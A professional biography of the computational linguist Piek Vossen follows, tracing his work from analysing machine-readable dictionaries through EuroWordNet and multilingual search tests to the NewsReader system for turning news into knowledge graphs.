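# Piek Vossen: a professional biography, from dictionary research to communicative robots

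## Vossen's career and his doctoral research on dictionaries

Piek Vossen (born 1960) is a Dutch computational linguist and full professor of computational lexicology at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam. Computational lexicology uses computers to study words and their meanings, for the benefit of both people and programs. Vossen began by researching dictionaries, then linked word networks across languages, and later built programs that read the news and robots that learn in conversation.

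Vossen studied Dutch and general linguistics at the University of Amsterdam and took his doctorate there. The main dates below come from VU Amsterdam's profile page, *prof. dr. PTJM Vossen*, and his own page, *Prof.Dr. Piek Th.J.M. Vossen*.

| Year | Post or honour |
|---|---|
| 1995 | PhD cum laude, University of Amsterdam, 10 March |
| 1999–2001 | Sail Labs, a company |
| 2000 | Founder of the Global WordNet Association, and its president until 2024 |
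| 2001–2009 | Chief technology officer of Irion Technologies |
| 2006 | Founder and head of his research lab at the VU |
| 2012 | Member of the Royal Holland Society of Sciences |
| 2013 | Spinoza Prize |
| 2014 | Enlighten Your Research prize for work with big data |
| 2015 | Knight in the Order of the Netherlands Lion |
| 2017 | Member of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences |

He founded the lab three years before he left Irion, so his work in industry and at the university overlapped. The VU's page and his own both list him as full professor and head of the lab. The VU's page still lists him as co-president of the Global WordNet Association, though his own page gives 2024 as the end of his presidency.

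### Dictionaries as data

A program that works with meaning needs information about a great many words, and writing it all by hand is slow. Around 1990 several research groups turned to machine-readable dictionaries, which are stored as data so that a program can analyse their definitions. Lexicographers had already split each word into its senses, the distinct meanings it can have, and written a short description of each.

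At the University of Amsterdam, two projects, ASCOT and LINKS, extracted first the grammatical information and then the definitions from the 1978 *Longman Dictionary of Contemporary English*. Longman was convenient because its editors wrote for learners, explained hard words using a restricted list of easy ones, and had used computers to keep the book consistent. The European project ACQUILEX then added other languages, and Amsterdam began working with the Van Dale dictionary of contemporary Dutch. *ACQUILEX (BRA-3030)*, from the University of Cambridge, described a plan to derive a hierarchy of meanings from English, Italian and Dutch dictionaries for a common part of the vocabulary, then merge the three into one knowledge base with a shared conceptual structure. The partners meant to test the result in a prototype that would analyse some English and generate Dutch or Italian from it. A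 second phase, ACQUILEX-II, added large collections of text, which contain information on usage and frequency that dictionaries lack.

The group had to recover the structure of every definition, because searching definitions for a word was not enough to get at their meaning. Meijs and Vossen (1990), in *Het computationele lexicon op ware grootte* ("The computational lexicon at full scale"), gave the example of *dog*, which occurs in Longman's definitions of both *Afghan*, a dog, and *bark*, a sound. The group coded each defining word for its part of speech and inflection, searched for recurring patterns, and wrote a parser (a program that analyses grammatical structure) to find the head of each definition and the words that qualified it. This produced about 65,000 analysed definitions.

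The head of a definition usually names the class that a thing belongs to, and the rest sets the thing apart from other members. But in definitions that open with "a part of", "a group of" or "a piece of", the head only expresses a relation, and the informative noun comes after *of*. The parser had to distinguish these two kinds of head to avoid classifying a petal, for example, as a kind of part.

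The other difficulty was that the defining words themselves have several senses. Longman lists ten senses for *body*, and its lexicographers used at least four of them to define other words. Meijs and Vossen looked at how far they could exclude wrong senses in advance by combining the information they already had. Choosing one wrong sense misplaces every word below it.

Once the analysis was in a database, the researchers could search the dictionary by meaning, for example for every instrument used for measuring or every entry with the property *blue*. They also counted the adjectives before the heads and found that perceptual properties were prominent, especially shape and size.

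### From bluebell to thing, and round again

The next step was to take the head of a definition, look it up in the same dictionary, take the head of *that* definition, and carry on. Meijs and Vossen (1991), in *In So Many Words*, followed the word *bluebell* upwards through Longman:

| Word | Head of its definition | What the rest of the definition adds |
|---|---|---|
| bluebell | flower | blue, bell-shaped |
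| flower (sense 2) | plant | people grow it for the beauty of its flowers |
| plant | thing | living, with leaves and roots, usually growing in earth |
| thing | object | material |
| object | thing | nothing |

The second row shows why the choice of sense matters. The first sense of "flower" is the part of a plant that produces seeds or fruit, and a program that picked this sense would classify bluebells as plant parts.

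Such a chain is useful because a word can inherit information from the words above it. Longman's entry for *bluebell* does not mention being alive, but a program can infer from the definition of *plant*, two steps up, that a bluebell is alive and has leaves and roots. The lexicographers needed to write these facts down only once for them to apply to every word below *plant*. Similarly, *cake* and *bun* inherit the general properties of food, such as being edible and having a taste. These inferences are presumptions, not certainties, because definitions describe what is typical. Longman's definition of *plant*, for example, describes plants as growing "usu. in earth".

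Every chain of this kind must end in a circle, because lexicographers can define the words of a language only with other words of that language. The 1990 article reports that the top of the hierarchy was poor. The words there had many senses, and their definitions were often too vague to understand without examples. *Animal* and *creature* led to each other, with no link to *human being* or *plant*. *Liquid* and *gas* stood under *substance*, but *solid* did not. Since the bad cases were few, Meijs and Vossen suggested isolating them and, if necessary, replacing them by hand with a small set of basic concepts.

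By 1991 they had a more theoretical answer. They argued that all nouns trace back to a few basic types (individuals, masses and collectives), which are defined by grammar. Vossen developed this idea in *The end of the chain* (1994), a chapter on where decomposition leads. The types come from Functional Grammar, the theory of the Amsterdam linguist Simon Dik, who held that people store all non-perceptual knowledge in verbal form. They are therefore a theoretical choice, whereas the circle at the top is found in the dictionary itself.

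### Private meaning

Definitions also become less informative when a reader looks up the qualifying words instead of the heads. These soon lead to words for things that people see, hear or touch, which Longman's lexicographers could do little to explain. They defined *blue* as "having the colour blue" and one sense of *colour* by listing red, blue, green and so on. The definition of *round* led to *circular*, which led back to *round*.

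Meijs and Vossen concluded that the words in such definitions only point to an image from perception. Their point concerns grounding, the current term for connecting words to perception, people and events as well as to other words. They added that people can talk about colours and sounds but can convey the experience itself only by pointing at the colour or playing the tune. However many connections there are between words, one speaker can never be sure that another attaches exactly the same concept to a word. The paper calls the part of meaning that words cannot convey "private meaning" and puts it at the centre of every definition, which makes all definitions approximate.

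Anyone with the dictionary can find the circles. No dictionary contains the mental images, so for these the paper relies on psychology, including Shepard and Metzler's experiments in which people rotated three-dimensional objects in their minds. For the claim that everything else is verbal, it relies on Dik, who asked why languages differ so much, and why translation is so hard, if all people share one conceptual language. But people could share a stock of concepts and still combine them differently into words. A reader could accept every chain in the paper and reject its account of the mind. Either way, a program with only definitions cannot get from *blue* to anything blue. Vossen later took up this problem in his work with robots.

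### Chocolate in Dutch and English

ACQUILEX made it possible to run the same procedure on a second language. Meijs and Vossen paired English and Dutch words through Van Dale's bilingual dictionary and compared each word's place in its own language's hierarchy. The two hierarchies had a similar overall shape, but large parts of them did not match.

Their main example was chocolate, which Longman's lexicographers classed as a substance, while Van Dale's classed *chocolade* as a *genotmiddel*, roughly a means of enjoyment that one eats or drinks. *Middel* ("means") was one of the major nodes in the Dutch hierarchy, with thousands of word senses below it. In English, only 31 senses fell under *means*, among them *access* and *approach*. The difference arises because Dutch has compounds such as *vervoermiddel* (means of transport), *hulpmiddel* (means of help) and *voedingsmiddel* (means of nutrition),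 where English has *vehicle*, *instrument* and *food*, which don't bring the word *means* to mind.

Similar differences appeared within English. Longman's lexicographers put soap and spice under *product*, although both are substances, and skin under *covering*, although it is part of the body. They defined a blanket primarily as a covering and a carpet primarily as a material, although both cover things and are made of some material. Meijs and Vossen attributed most of these differences to lexicographers defining some things by what they are for and others by what they consist of.

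They thought the differences might come from inconsistent lexicographers, in which case the dictionary should be corrected, or might be meaningful. They believed that both happen in practice, and built their theory on the second explanation. On that theory, a definition gives the perspective from which a word presents an object, rather than singling the object out from all others. *Chocolate* and *chocolade* have the same reference, meaning that they pick out the same thing or event in the world, but they stand for different concepts, a distinction taken from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. Dutch speakers can call the same water *theewater* or *koffiewater* depending on which drink they are about to make, while to a chemist it is H2O either way. English speakers still say *sunrise* long after learning that the sun does not rise. On this view, experts aim for complete knowledge of the object,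 whereas knowledge of a word covers only what is typical of one way of looking at it.

The comparison is good evidence about vocabularies, because it covers thousands of senses, more than anyone could survey by reading, and shows which general classes each language has ready words for. It is much weaker evidence about the languages themselves, because it used only one dictionary for each, and the two dictionaries differed in more than language. Longman's restricted defining vocabulary alone could have led its writers to prefer some class words over others, so editorial policy may explain part of the gap between 31 and thousands.

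The comparison shows very little about speakers. Meijs and Vossen thought that the *middel* compounds had probably prompted the Dutch lexicographers to choose *middel* as a class word. That explains the definitions without any assumption about what Dutch people think about when they eat chocolate. Finding out whether they associate it more with enjoyment than English speakers do would require testing speakers, for instance by asking them to sort objects or judge how similar they are. Since any language can express any content, Meijs and Vossen left room only for a very weak version of the idea that language shapes thought.

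### The thesis: things, stuff and the words for them

Vossen's 439-page doctoral thesis, *Grammatical and Conceptual Individuation in the Lexicon* (1995), appeared as a book in an Amsterdam linguistics series. Rudi Gebruers reviewed it in seven pages in the *International Journal of Lexicography* (1998). The thesis returns to the individuals, masses and collectives that Vossen had found at the top of the noun hierarchy. To individuate something is to treat it as a separate unit that one can count. Grammar makes this distinction by allowing *two cars* but not *two sands*. People also individuate things in thought, and the thesis is about how grammatical and conceptual individuation are related.

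Joosten (2003), in *Accounts of the Count-Mass Distinction*, sorted about thirty studies of the distinction into four camps. Some linguists hold that it is purely grammatical, citing the plural *oats* and the singular *wheat*. Others locate it in the world, since water added to water is still water, while a car added to a car makes two cars. A third camp, in which Joosten places Vossen's thesis, locates it in how speakers conceive of things. The fourth holds that nouns themselves are neither count nor mass and that the distinction depends only on the surrounding phrase, as in "hire more car for less money".

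The noun *furniture* supports the third camp. English speakers cannot say *two furnitures*, even though chairs and tables are separate objects. A theory based only on the world would predict a noun that people can count. The grammar makes sense if the noun presents the objects as an undivided whole, without regard to what each is for. This is the same idea as perspective in the dictionary work, where a word changes how people view the same objects.

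Joosten raises two objections to this camp. English speakers count peas but not rice, and he finds it *ad hoc* to explain this by a difference in how they conceive of the two. (*Pea* owes its plural partly to an accident, because speakers mistook the final *s* of an older form, *pese*, for a plural ending.) The camp also has trouble explaining why so many nouns switch between countable and uncountable, as *beer* does in "three beers", unless the dictionary lists nearly every noun twice. Joosten's own answer combines all four approaches. He objects to the camp as a whole, but its members disagree about how much in language is arbitrary, so his objections do not settle how well Vossen's version handles these problems. The first objection is still relevant to the whole line of work. If some grammatical differences between nouns are accidents of history, some differences between definitions may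 be too, and a researcher needs evidence from outside the dictionary to tell which.

At a workshop in Chicago seven months after receiving his doctorate, Vossen applied the distinction between words and concepts to database design. *The Linguistic versus Cognitive Role of Classifying Nouns* (Vossen, 1995) argues that most databases mix up knowledge of words with knowledge of the world. Their builders write CAR in capitals and assume they have a concept instead of the word *car*. But *vehicle* and *traffic* can also refer to cars, and *traffic*, unlike *vehicle*, is uncountable.

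His alternative was a knowledge base for English and Dutch nouns with two levels. The first holds the things that words can name, and only this level describes the world in full. The second records how each word presents those things, which explains how people use the word. In support, he cited his analysis of the English and Dutch dictionaries. The anthropologist Brent Berlin had claimed that vocabularies form an orderly taxonomy like a naturalist's, but Vossen found very different patterns in the two dictionaries.

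The two levels also offered a way around a difficulty in the ACQUILEX plan. Merging Dutch and English into a single hierarchy would force a choice between classifying chocolate as a substance and classifying it as a means of enjoyment. With separate levels, each language can keep its own classification while both words are linked to the same thing. EuroWordNet, which started in 1996, faced the practical problem of building those links for many languages at once.

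## EuroWordNet and its tests in commercial search, 1996–2009

EuroWordNet built networks of words for several European languages and linked them so that a program could find a word's nearest equivalent in another language. The project was modeled on WordNet, an English database from Princeton University. The European Commission funded it from March 1996 to mid-1999, and Vossen coordinated it from the University of Amsterdam.

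WordNet's basic unit is the synset, a set of words that can stand for the same concept. In *EuroWordNet General Document*, Vossen (1999) gave the example of the synset containing *car*, *auto*, *automobile*, *machine* and *motorcar*. Relations connect it to the more general *motor vehicle*, to more specific synsets such as *cab* and *patrol car*, and to parts such as *bumper*. A word with several senses belongs to several synsets. Such a network, in any language, is called a wordnet. A program can use it to list kinds of vehicle or to find other words for a search term.

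The partners started with Dutch, Italian, Spanish and English, and an extension added German, French, Czech and Estonian. Each language had its own team, and most teams reused existing dictionaries. The Dutch team drew on Van Dale, which Vossen already knew from ACQUILEX. Bertin, Xerox and Novell tried out the database in their own search software, with Lernout & Hauspie taking Novell's place during the project.

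### Separate networks, one index

In *Multilingual design of EuroWordNet*, Vossen, Diez-Orzas and Peters considered four ways to connect the languages. Linking each pair directly would allow the most exact translations, but eight languages make 28 pairs, and every new language would need links to all the others. An artificial language with its own hierarchy of concepts would need fewer links, but someone would have to design a hierarchy that suited every language and revise it whenever a new word did not fit. Using one real language as the hub would make the others depend on its way of dividing up meanings.

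Vossen and his colleagues chose a list of concepts with no hierarchy, the Inter-Lingual-Index (ILI). Each team linked its synsets to entries in the list, and synsets linked to the same entry count as equivalents. They chose this design for practical reasons, because the list was easy to maintain and adding a language hardly affected the existing ones. They accepted that such a list does not satisfy any theory of how people think.

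Each wordnet kept its own hierarchy. In the Dutch wordnet, *hond* ("dog") is classified as both a pet and a mammal. Italian has no equivalent of the word *pet*, so *cane* is classified only as a mammal. Both words link to the index entry for *dog*, so a program can translate one as the other even though their hierarchies differ.

Keeping this difference has several advantages. A program that rewrites Dutch text can replace *hond* with the Dutch word for a pet, whereas an Italian program with an artificial PET node would have no word to put there. Without that node, the Italian program can still find that dogs are pets by following the index to *hond*. Each team could also correct its own hierarchy without affecting the others, and researchers could still compare vocabularies, as Vossen had done with *chocolade*.

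Many words have no exact match in the index, so the teams labelled the links to show how the meanings relate. Dutch *hoofd* means a human head and *kop* an animal's, so both link to *head* as narrower terms. Spanish *dedo* can mean a finger or a toe, so it links to *finger* and *toe* as a broader term.

To make sure that the wordnets covered comparable vocabulary, all the teams started from about 1,300 base concepts, general meanings with an important role in the networks, and worked down to more specific ones. They also shared a top ontology, a classification of 63 basic distinctions, such as the one between objects and substances. Its labels are attached to index entries and apply to the wordnet meanings linked to those entries. For example, the index entry for *object* has the label Object, so the label also applies to the Dutch *voorwerp* and everything below it.

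The dictionary comparison had left open whether a difference between two hierarchies came from the language or from an inconsistent lexicographer. EuroWordNet's software made such cases easier to find by displaying two wordnets side by side and drawing lines between matching synsets. For instance, Dutch *vleeswaren* ("meat products") stood under food, while Spanish *carne* stood under tissue, fare and nourishment, which gave the Dutch team other classes to consider. A related Dutch word, *vlees*, also matched the index entry for *flesh*, which suggested a possible new link for the Spanish team. Vossen and colleagues regarded such a mismatch as either a mistake or a different way of encoding the same meaning, and a person still had to decide which.

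### Sizes and limits

The University of Amsterdam's *EuroWordNet Final Results* (1999) gives these sizes for the new wordnets:

| Language | Synsets | Word senses | Links to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 44,015 | 70,201 | 53,448 |
| Italian | 40,428 | 48,499 | 71,789 |
| Spanish | 23,370 | 50,526 | 21,236 |
| French | 22,745 | 32,809 | 22,730 |
| German | 15,132 | 20,453 | 16,347 |
| Czech | 12,824 | 19,949 | 12,824 |
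| Estonian | 7,678 | 13,839 | 9,004 |

The Princeton WordNet had 94,515 synsets at the time. A later catalogue entry, ISLRN's *EuroWordNet Czech* (2014), lists 48,529 synsets for Italian and 9,317 for Estonian. It lists only 48,499 Italian word senses, and every synset contains at least one word sense, so at least one of the two Italian figures must be wrong.

The wordnets mainly cover nouns and verbs, and include adjectives and adverbs only where they relate to a noun or verb. They were also expensive for companies, whereas the Princeton WordNet was free. A licence to resell products containing the Dutch wordnet cost about €11,000, while a university paid €440 to use it for research.

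The index was also limited because it came from English. In *Towards a Universal Index of Meaning*, Vossen, Peters and Gonzalo reported that 16% of the Dutch nouns and 11% of the verbs had no equivalent in it. One such verb is *klunen*, to walk on skates over land from one stretch of frozen water to the next. The Dutch team could link it only indirectly, through *walk* and *skate*.

They also counted the concepts that the first four languages all had words for, and found 7,736 for nouns and 1,632 for verbs. These were 24% and 22% of the concepts that the Dutch, Italian and Spanish wordnets covered between them. The figures are weak evidence of universal meanings. The teams had started from the same base concepts, which raised the overlap, and a concept without an English word could not be counted. The overlap could also be too low, because WordNet often splits a word into very fine senses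 and two teams could link the same meaning to different entries.

Vossen and colleagues therefore began to revise the index. They grouped senses that differed only slightly, and senses that were regularly related, such as *school* as a building and as an institution. This raised the overlap for verbs from 1,632 to 3,051, but the overlap for nouns rose only from 7,736 to 8,183. Some increase was inevitable, since broader entries match more often. They also proposed adding concepts that English lacked if at least two other languages had them. This rule would still exclude a word like *klunen* if only Dutch had it.

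Later projects also dealt with the cost. According to *SemEval-2007 Task 01* (Agirre, Lopez de Lacalle and colleagues, 2007), the wordnets from MEANING, a European project described below, were publicly available by 2007. In 2016 Vossen, Fellbaum and others introduced a successor to the index, the Collaborative Interlingual Index, which has an open licence and accepts new concepts from any participating wordnet. Each concept needs an English definition, so English is still the working language.

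Vossen founded the Global WordNet Association with Christiane Fellbaum of Princeton to continue the cooperation after the funding ended. It promotes new wordnets, common standards and links between languages. By September 2001, the University of Amsterdam's *Building a multilingual database with wordnets for several European languages* listed wordnets under way for twelve more languages, including Greek, Russian and Basque. The association's ninth conference, in Singapore in 2018, had a special day on wordnets and word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers that a program learns from text. Bond, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2018), in *Proceedings of the 9th Global Wordnet Conference*, counted 41 full papers. The Dutch wordnet later became part of Cornetto, a database that Vossen worked on at the VU.

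### From the university to Irion

After EuroWordNet, Vossen moved to Sail Labs and then to Irion Technologies, a language-technology company in Delft. According to VU Amsterdam, he worked in industry on search across languages, text classification and dialogue systems.

A general wordnet lacks many of the terms in a company's documents and contains many senses that never occur there. *Extending, trimming and fusing WordNet for technical documents* (2001) describes a tool for adapting a wordnet to such documents. The tool extracted terms from the documents and added them to the WordNet hierarchy. It then removed unlikely senses, judging each by how prominent the words of its definition were in the collection. In a test of cross-language search, selecting senses this way improved results by 7–11%. The method probably suits technical documents especially well, since a term tends to keep the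 same meaning throughout a collection.

Researchers disagreed about whether wordnets could help with search in general. A program can use a wordnet to add synonyms to a query or to the documents, so that a search for *funeral* also finds documents that mention *burial*. This should raise recall, the share of relevant documents that the program finds. But if the program adds synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, it lowers precision, the share of its results that are relevant.

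In 1994 Ellen Voorhees found that adding words from WordNet made search worse. She argued that linguistic techniques help only if they are nearly perfect, and that statistical methods already capture much of the same information. That year Mark Sanderson created artificial ambiguity by merging random pairs of words, such as *banana* and *kalashnikov*. He concluded that a program would have to choose the right sense at least 90% of the time to be useful. Vossen, Farwell and colleagues replied in *Meaningful results for Information Retrieval in the MEANING project* that the problem lay in how earlier systems had used wordnets.

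Their own system was TwentyOne, a search engine that the Dutch research institute TNO had developed in the 1990s and Irion had developed further. It first found relevant documents statistically, then looked for the phrases in them that best matched the query. In *Validation of MEANING2*, Vossen, Rigau and colleagues (2005) explained that a phrase scored highest if it contained all the concepts in the query, preferably in the same words. A document containing "beast feast" could therefore match the query "animal party", but one with the exact words ranked higher. The engine compared only which concepts occurred together, so it could not distinguish an animal party from a party animal.

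MEANING supplied wordnets for English, Spanish, Italian, Catalan and Basque, all linked through an index based on WordNet. Irion could import them easily because its network followed the EuroWordNet design. The project also supplied subject labels, such as law or religion, for choosing between senses. A program assigned subjects to each article and to each phrase, using the neighbouring phrases as context. It then kept only the senses of a word that matched the phrase's subject. If none did, it kept those that matched the article's subject, and if neither subject matched, it kept all the senses. This removed about half of the possible concepts.

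### Tests on news and pictures

Vossen was testing his own company's product in these experiments, although his co-authors came from universities and from EFE, the Spanish news agency that supplied some of the data. They compared versions of TwentyOne with each other, not with a competing search engine. One version used only the words in the text's noun phrases, another added synonyms and translations for every sense of those words, and another added them only for the selected senses.

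In the first test, on classification, the researchers trained a program on Reuters news articles from August 1996 and had it assign topic codes to 233 others. Its F-measure, which combines precision and recall, was 69.0 with plain text and 76.2 with selected wordnet senses. Extracting noun phrases without any wordnet raised the score to 73.5, so the wordnet accounts for only 2.7 of the 7.2 points gained. Adding the synonyms of every sense reduced the score to 70.4.

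For the search tests, they took short phrases from the documents and checked whether the engine returned the source document among its first ten results. They then repeated each search with a paraphrase, such as "detention cell" for "police cell", and with translations. They ran 96 queries on Reuters articles and about 105 on 29,511 EFE picture captions, most of them in Spanish. The table gives the percentage of queries that found their source.

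| Collection and query | No wordnet | All senses | Selected senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, original English | 79 | 64 | 71 |
| Reuters, English paraphrase | 25 | 29 | 31 |
| Reuters, Dutch translation | 8 | 36 | 35 |
| Reuters, French translation | 11 | 44 | 38 |
| EFE, original Spanish | 94 | 91 | 92 |
| EFE, Spanish paraphrase | 15 | 76 | 65 |
| EFE, English translation | 2 | 37 | 37 |
| EFE, Basque translation | 1 | 48 | 44 |

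Wordnets made the original queries less successful, which agrees with Voorhees's findings. They helped greatly with the EFE paraphrases, but the researchers had made these by substituting synonyms, which is exactly the problem a wordnet can solve. For translated queries, the version without a wordnet contained no translations, so the large gains show that some translation is better than none. A comparison with an ordinary bilingual dictionary would have been fairer.

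Vossen and colleagues attributed the smaller loss on the original EFE queries to phrase matching, which they had not used for the Reuters searches. That explanation supports their reply that it matters how a system uses a wordnet. But they had also changed the document collection and the wordnets, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of phrase matching.

The benefit of choosing between senses was less clear. On the EFE captions it often removed useful synonyms, but the researchers pointed out that it put the right caption first more often. The difference was one query for the paraphrases (39 against 38), none for Basque, and five for English translations (21 against 16).

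The researchers also tested the engine with three users at EFE's head office in Madrid. Each user had 21 tasks in three sets of seven, with twenty minutes and a different version of the engine for each set. They rotated the versions so that each covered all 21 tasks. In one task, the user had to find a picture of a funeral in Medellín. The instructions used the common word *entierro*, but the relevant captions used the rarer *sepelio*.

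| Total for three users | No wordnet | All senses | Selected senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 110 | 64 | 56 |
| Pictures rejected | 57 | 28 | 27 |
| Pictures accepted | 20 | 19 | 24 |
| All actions | 295 | 172 | 168 |

Vossen and colleagues concluded that wordnets had doubled the users' productivity. Users needed about half as many searches, but they accepted only a few more pictures, and could accept several for one task. The two versions with wordnets differed little in the total number of actions. There were only three users, so one person's habits could affect the totals considerably. The researchers had deliberately chosen tasks that were hard for plain text search, and *MCR for CLIR* acknowledges that this biased the results. The test therefore supports using wordnets when a searcher's words differ from those in the captions, but does not show how often that happens in a journalist's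 normal work.

### The 2007 test

Vossen and several of the same researchers then organised a public test on a standard collection of 29,375 English newspaper articles and 201 search topics. People had already judged which articles were relevant to each topic. Two outside teams and the organisers each supplied a program for choosing word senses, and a simplified version of TwentyOne ran all the searches. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant articles appear near the top of the results.

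For English topics, Agirre and colleagues reported a score of 0.360 without a wordnet. Adding the synonyms of every sense to the topics reduced the score to 0.161, and the best of the three programs reached only 0.304. For Spanish topics, translation through the wordnets raised the score from 0.145 to 0.268. The organisers' program for choosing senses scored 0.266, and choosing a sense at random scored 0.262, probably because many senses of a word have the same translation. Selecting senses did reduce the size of the index, from 58 million words to 21 million.

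This was a better test of everyday search than the earlier ones, because the organisers had not picked the topics to suit wordnets. The results for English agree with both Voorhees and Sanderson. In separate tests, the organisers' program chose the right sense less than 60% of the time, far below Sanderson's 90%. But the simplified engine had no phrase matching, on which Vossen and colleagues had based much of their reply. It also cut off long queries, which made the results for expanded topics unreliable. The organisers also suspected that the relevance judgements favoured systems without sense selection, because the judged articles were mainly ones that such systems had found. Settling the dispute would have required running the full engine on ordinary topics like these.

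## The VU Amsterdam chair, the Spinoza Prize and computer reading of news

In 2006, while still working at Irion, Vossen became a professor at VU Amsterdam and founded his research lab there.

The lab began as the Computational Lexicology and Terminology Lab (CLTL) and is now the Computational Linguistics and Text Mining Lab. CLTL says its focus has moved from words and terms to the broader fields of AI and computational linguistics. Vossen now leads it with Antske Fokkens. Its staff study what texts refer to, whose perspective they express, how to represent meaning, and why large language models produce false or biased statements.

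They also teach two master's programmes. One is a one-year programme that VU Amsterdam lists as Text Mining, though the lab now calls it Language and AI. Its students usually write their thesis during an internship. The other is a two-year research master's in human language technology, for graduates in linguistics or computer science.

### Cornetto, DutchSemCor and KYOTO

The lab's work on news built on three projects. Cornetto (2006–2008) combined the Dutch wordnet with the Referentiebestand Nederlands, a database that describes how Dutch words behave in sentences. Part of Cornetto was proprietary, so in 2013 and 2014 the lab replaced that part with open material to make a free version, Open Dutch WordNet. CLTL gives its size as 116,992 synsets, but 60,743 of these come from the English WordNet and still have no Dutch word. That leaves about 56,000 with Dutch words, compared with 44,015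 synsets in the Dutch part of EuroWordNet.

DutchSemCor added Dutch text with words labelled by sense. A program can learn from these examples which contexts go with which sense, which dictionaries hardly show. KYOTO (2009–2011) moved from word senses to facts. Its programs extracted events from text and helped to build ontologies, which are sets of logical definitions that a computer can reason with.

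### From a headline to a knowledge graph

NewsReader combined these lines of work. Vossen coordinated the project from January 2013 to January 2016, with research groups in Trento and San Sebastián and the companies LexisNexis, ScraperWiki and SynerScope. The European Union contributed €2.8 million, according to the project's fact sheet.

LexisNexis estimated that it added over a million articles to its news archive every working day. A search engine can find articles in such an archive, but people still have to read them to learn what happened. *NewsReader* (Vossen, Agerri and colleagues, 2016) described a system that reads articles in English, Dutch, Spanish and Italian and stores their content in a knowledge graph. Every fact in the graph is a triple of subject, relation and object, for example "this sale", "has seller", "Qatar".

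On 17 June 2013 Al Arabiya published the headline "Qatar Holding sells 10% stake in Porsche to founding families". The system processes such a text in five steps:

1. It divides the text into words, finds the names, and looks for each one in DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia.
2. It finds the word that expresses the event, *sells*, and works out who is selling, who is buying and what changes hands.
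3. It converts time expressions to calendar dates, so that English *yesterday* and Spanish *ayer* give the same result. This headline contains no time expression, so the system uses the date of publication.
4. It groups the words in the article that refer to the same event, starting with repeated words and adding words whose WordNet senses are close. In one article it grouped *shot* with *injured*.
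5. It creates one entry in the graph for each event, participant and time, and links the entry to every passage that mentions it.

The last step connects words to the things they refer to, so the graph needs only one entry for Porsche even if thousands of articles mention it. The links to the passages also preserve provenance, the record of who said something, when and where, and let users check facts against the original words.

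The system can then draw conclusions using a hand-built ontology with 63 classes of event. For example, if an article reports that someone joined a company, the system infers that this person worked there afterwards but not before. DBpedia tends to list only a company's current managers, but dated events can be used to work out who held a post earlier.

### Merging two reports

*The Telegraph* reported the same sale as "Porsche family buys back 10 pc stake from Qatar". The system compares the type of event, the time and the participants to decide whether two reports describe the same event. Its designers can set how closely each must match. For a verb such as *say*, the speaker must be the same, because many people say things on the same day.

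A diagram in the paper shows the two headlines merged into one sale, but Vossen and colleagues acknowledged that this is hard to achieve. *Buy* and *sell* share no synset in WordNet because they present a sale from opposite sides. The system linked one seller to Qatar and the other to the Qatar Investment Authority, and it could not identify the "founding families". Only very loose settings would merge the reports, but these also merge many events that should stay separate, while strict settings merge hardly anything.

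### Conflicting reports

Sources may also disagree about what happened. For such cases Vossen's group developed GRaSP, a model that stores an event once and records each source's view of it separately. van Son, Caselli and colleagues, in *GRaSP*, used the example of a birthday party. One sentence reports that John appreciates that Mary organised his party, and another that Bill said she did not organise it at all. The graph contains one party and one relation between the party and Mary, with two views attached:

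| Source | Did Mary organise the party? | Feeling about it |
|---|---|---|
| John | Yes | Positive |
| Bill | No | None expressed |

A user can look up who disputes a claim and what else those people have said. The graph leaves open who is right.

The system must also attach a denial to the correct part of a sentence. "Harry was not killed with a knife" normally means someone killed Harry in another way, so the denial applies to the knife, not the killing.

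Real disputes are often less clear-cut. Fokkens, Vossen and colleagues (2017) used statements about measles vaccination as an example in *GRaSP*. The World Health Organization estimated that vaccination had prevented 17.1 million deaths between 2000 and 2014, while another source said that a search had found 108 deaths resulting from measles vaccines. In the diagram, the first statement counts as a denial that vaccination causes death and the second as confirmation. But Fokkens and colleagues pointed out that the World Health Organization had only claimed that vaccination prevents deaths, and that one source could believe both statements. The diagram also doesn't show how good the evidence for either figure is.

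NewsReader's software could already attribute statements after verbs such as *say* and *believe* to the person quoted, and the rest of the text to its author. Fokkens and colleagues wrote that analysing perspectives automatically with high accuracy was a challenge for the future.

### Size and accuracy

NewsReader's largest collection consisted of English articles about the car industry from 2003 to 2015. The 2016 paper gives the number of articles as 2,498,633 in the text and 2,316,158 in a table. The system extracted about 42 million events and 1.1 billion triples from them, at roughly 4,000 articles an hour. It also processed 212,258 articles about the 2014 football World Cup and 627,341 Dutch documents that parliament had collected for its inquiry into the banking crisis.

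To measure accuracy, the team annotated 120 English news articles by hand, along with their translations into the other three languages. The table gives the English programs' F-measures on these articles and on standard tests.

| Task | Standard test | NewsReader's articles |
|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 91.4 | 70.9 |
| Finding who did what to whom | 85.6 | 34.8 |
| Finding time expressions | 84.7 | 80.5 |
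| Converting them to dates | 72.2 | 68.5 |

Different annotation rules explain part of the drop. For example, NewsReader's annotators included "the" when marking "the United States" as a name, while the standard test's annotations left it out, so a program could find the right country and still lose points. A widely used program from Stanford scored only 67.0 for names on the same articles.

The researchers tested how well NewsReader merged events, using a collection that pairs similar events, such as two celebrities entering rehabilitation clinics. NewsReader scored 43.4, while simply merging all events described with the same word scored 53.4. But the simple method used a program trained on that collection to find the events. When NewsReader received the events that human annotators had marked, it scored 59.4, slightly above the best competing system's 58.7. Its main weakness in this test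 was therefore finding the events.

The accuracy of the finished graph matters most to users. Raters compared 1,043 triples from 100 events with the original articles and judged 55% correct, counting a triple as wrong if any part was wrong. The figure was 70% without the events that the system had combined from several mentions. Both raters accepted only four of these 17 combinations.

The researchers also checked 52 events from which the ontology had produced conclusions, and found 21 fully correct. They argued that a good ontology filters out errors, because combinations that make no sense do not trigger its rules. As evidence, they noted that about 55% of the triples and 50% of the conclusions were correct, although some earlier steps had scored lower. This comparison is weak because only 40% of the checked events were fully correct, and because the raters judged only the triples that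 the system produced, whereas an F-measure also falls when a program misses something.

Many errors had identifiable causes. The English programs repeatedly mistook "US" for the dollar and linked the company Box to the ordinary object. DBpedia did not record that Heinz Branitzki had been Porsche's interim chief executive, so a search for chief executives would have missed him. In a separate test, programs had to put the events involving a person or company in order, and all scored below 15. The team found that its programs relied too much on single sentences, although articles often give the participants and the date in different places.

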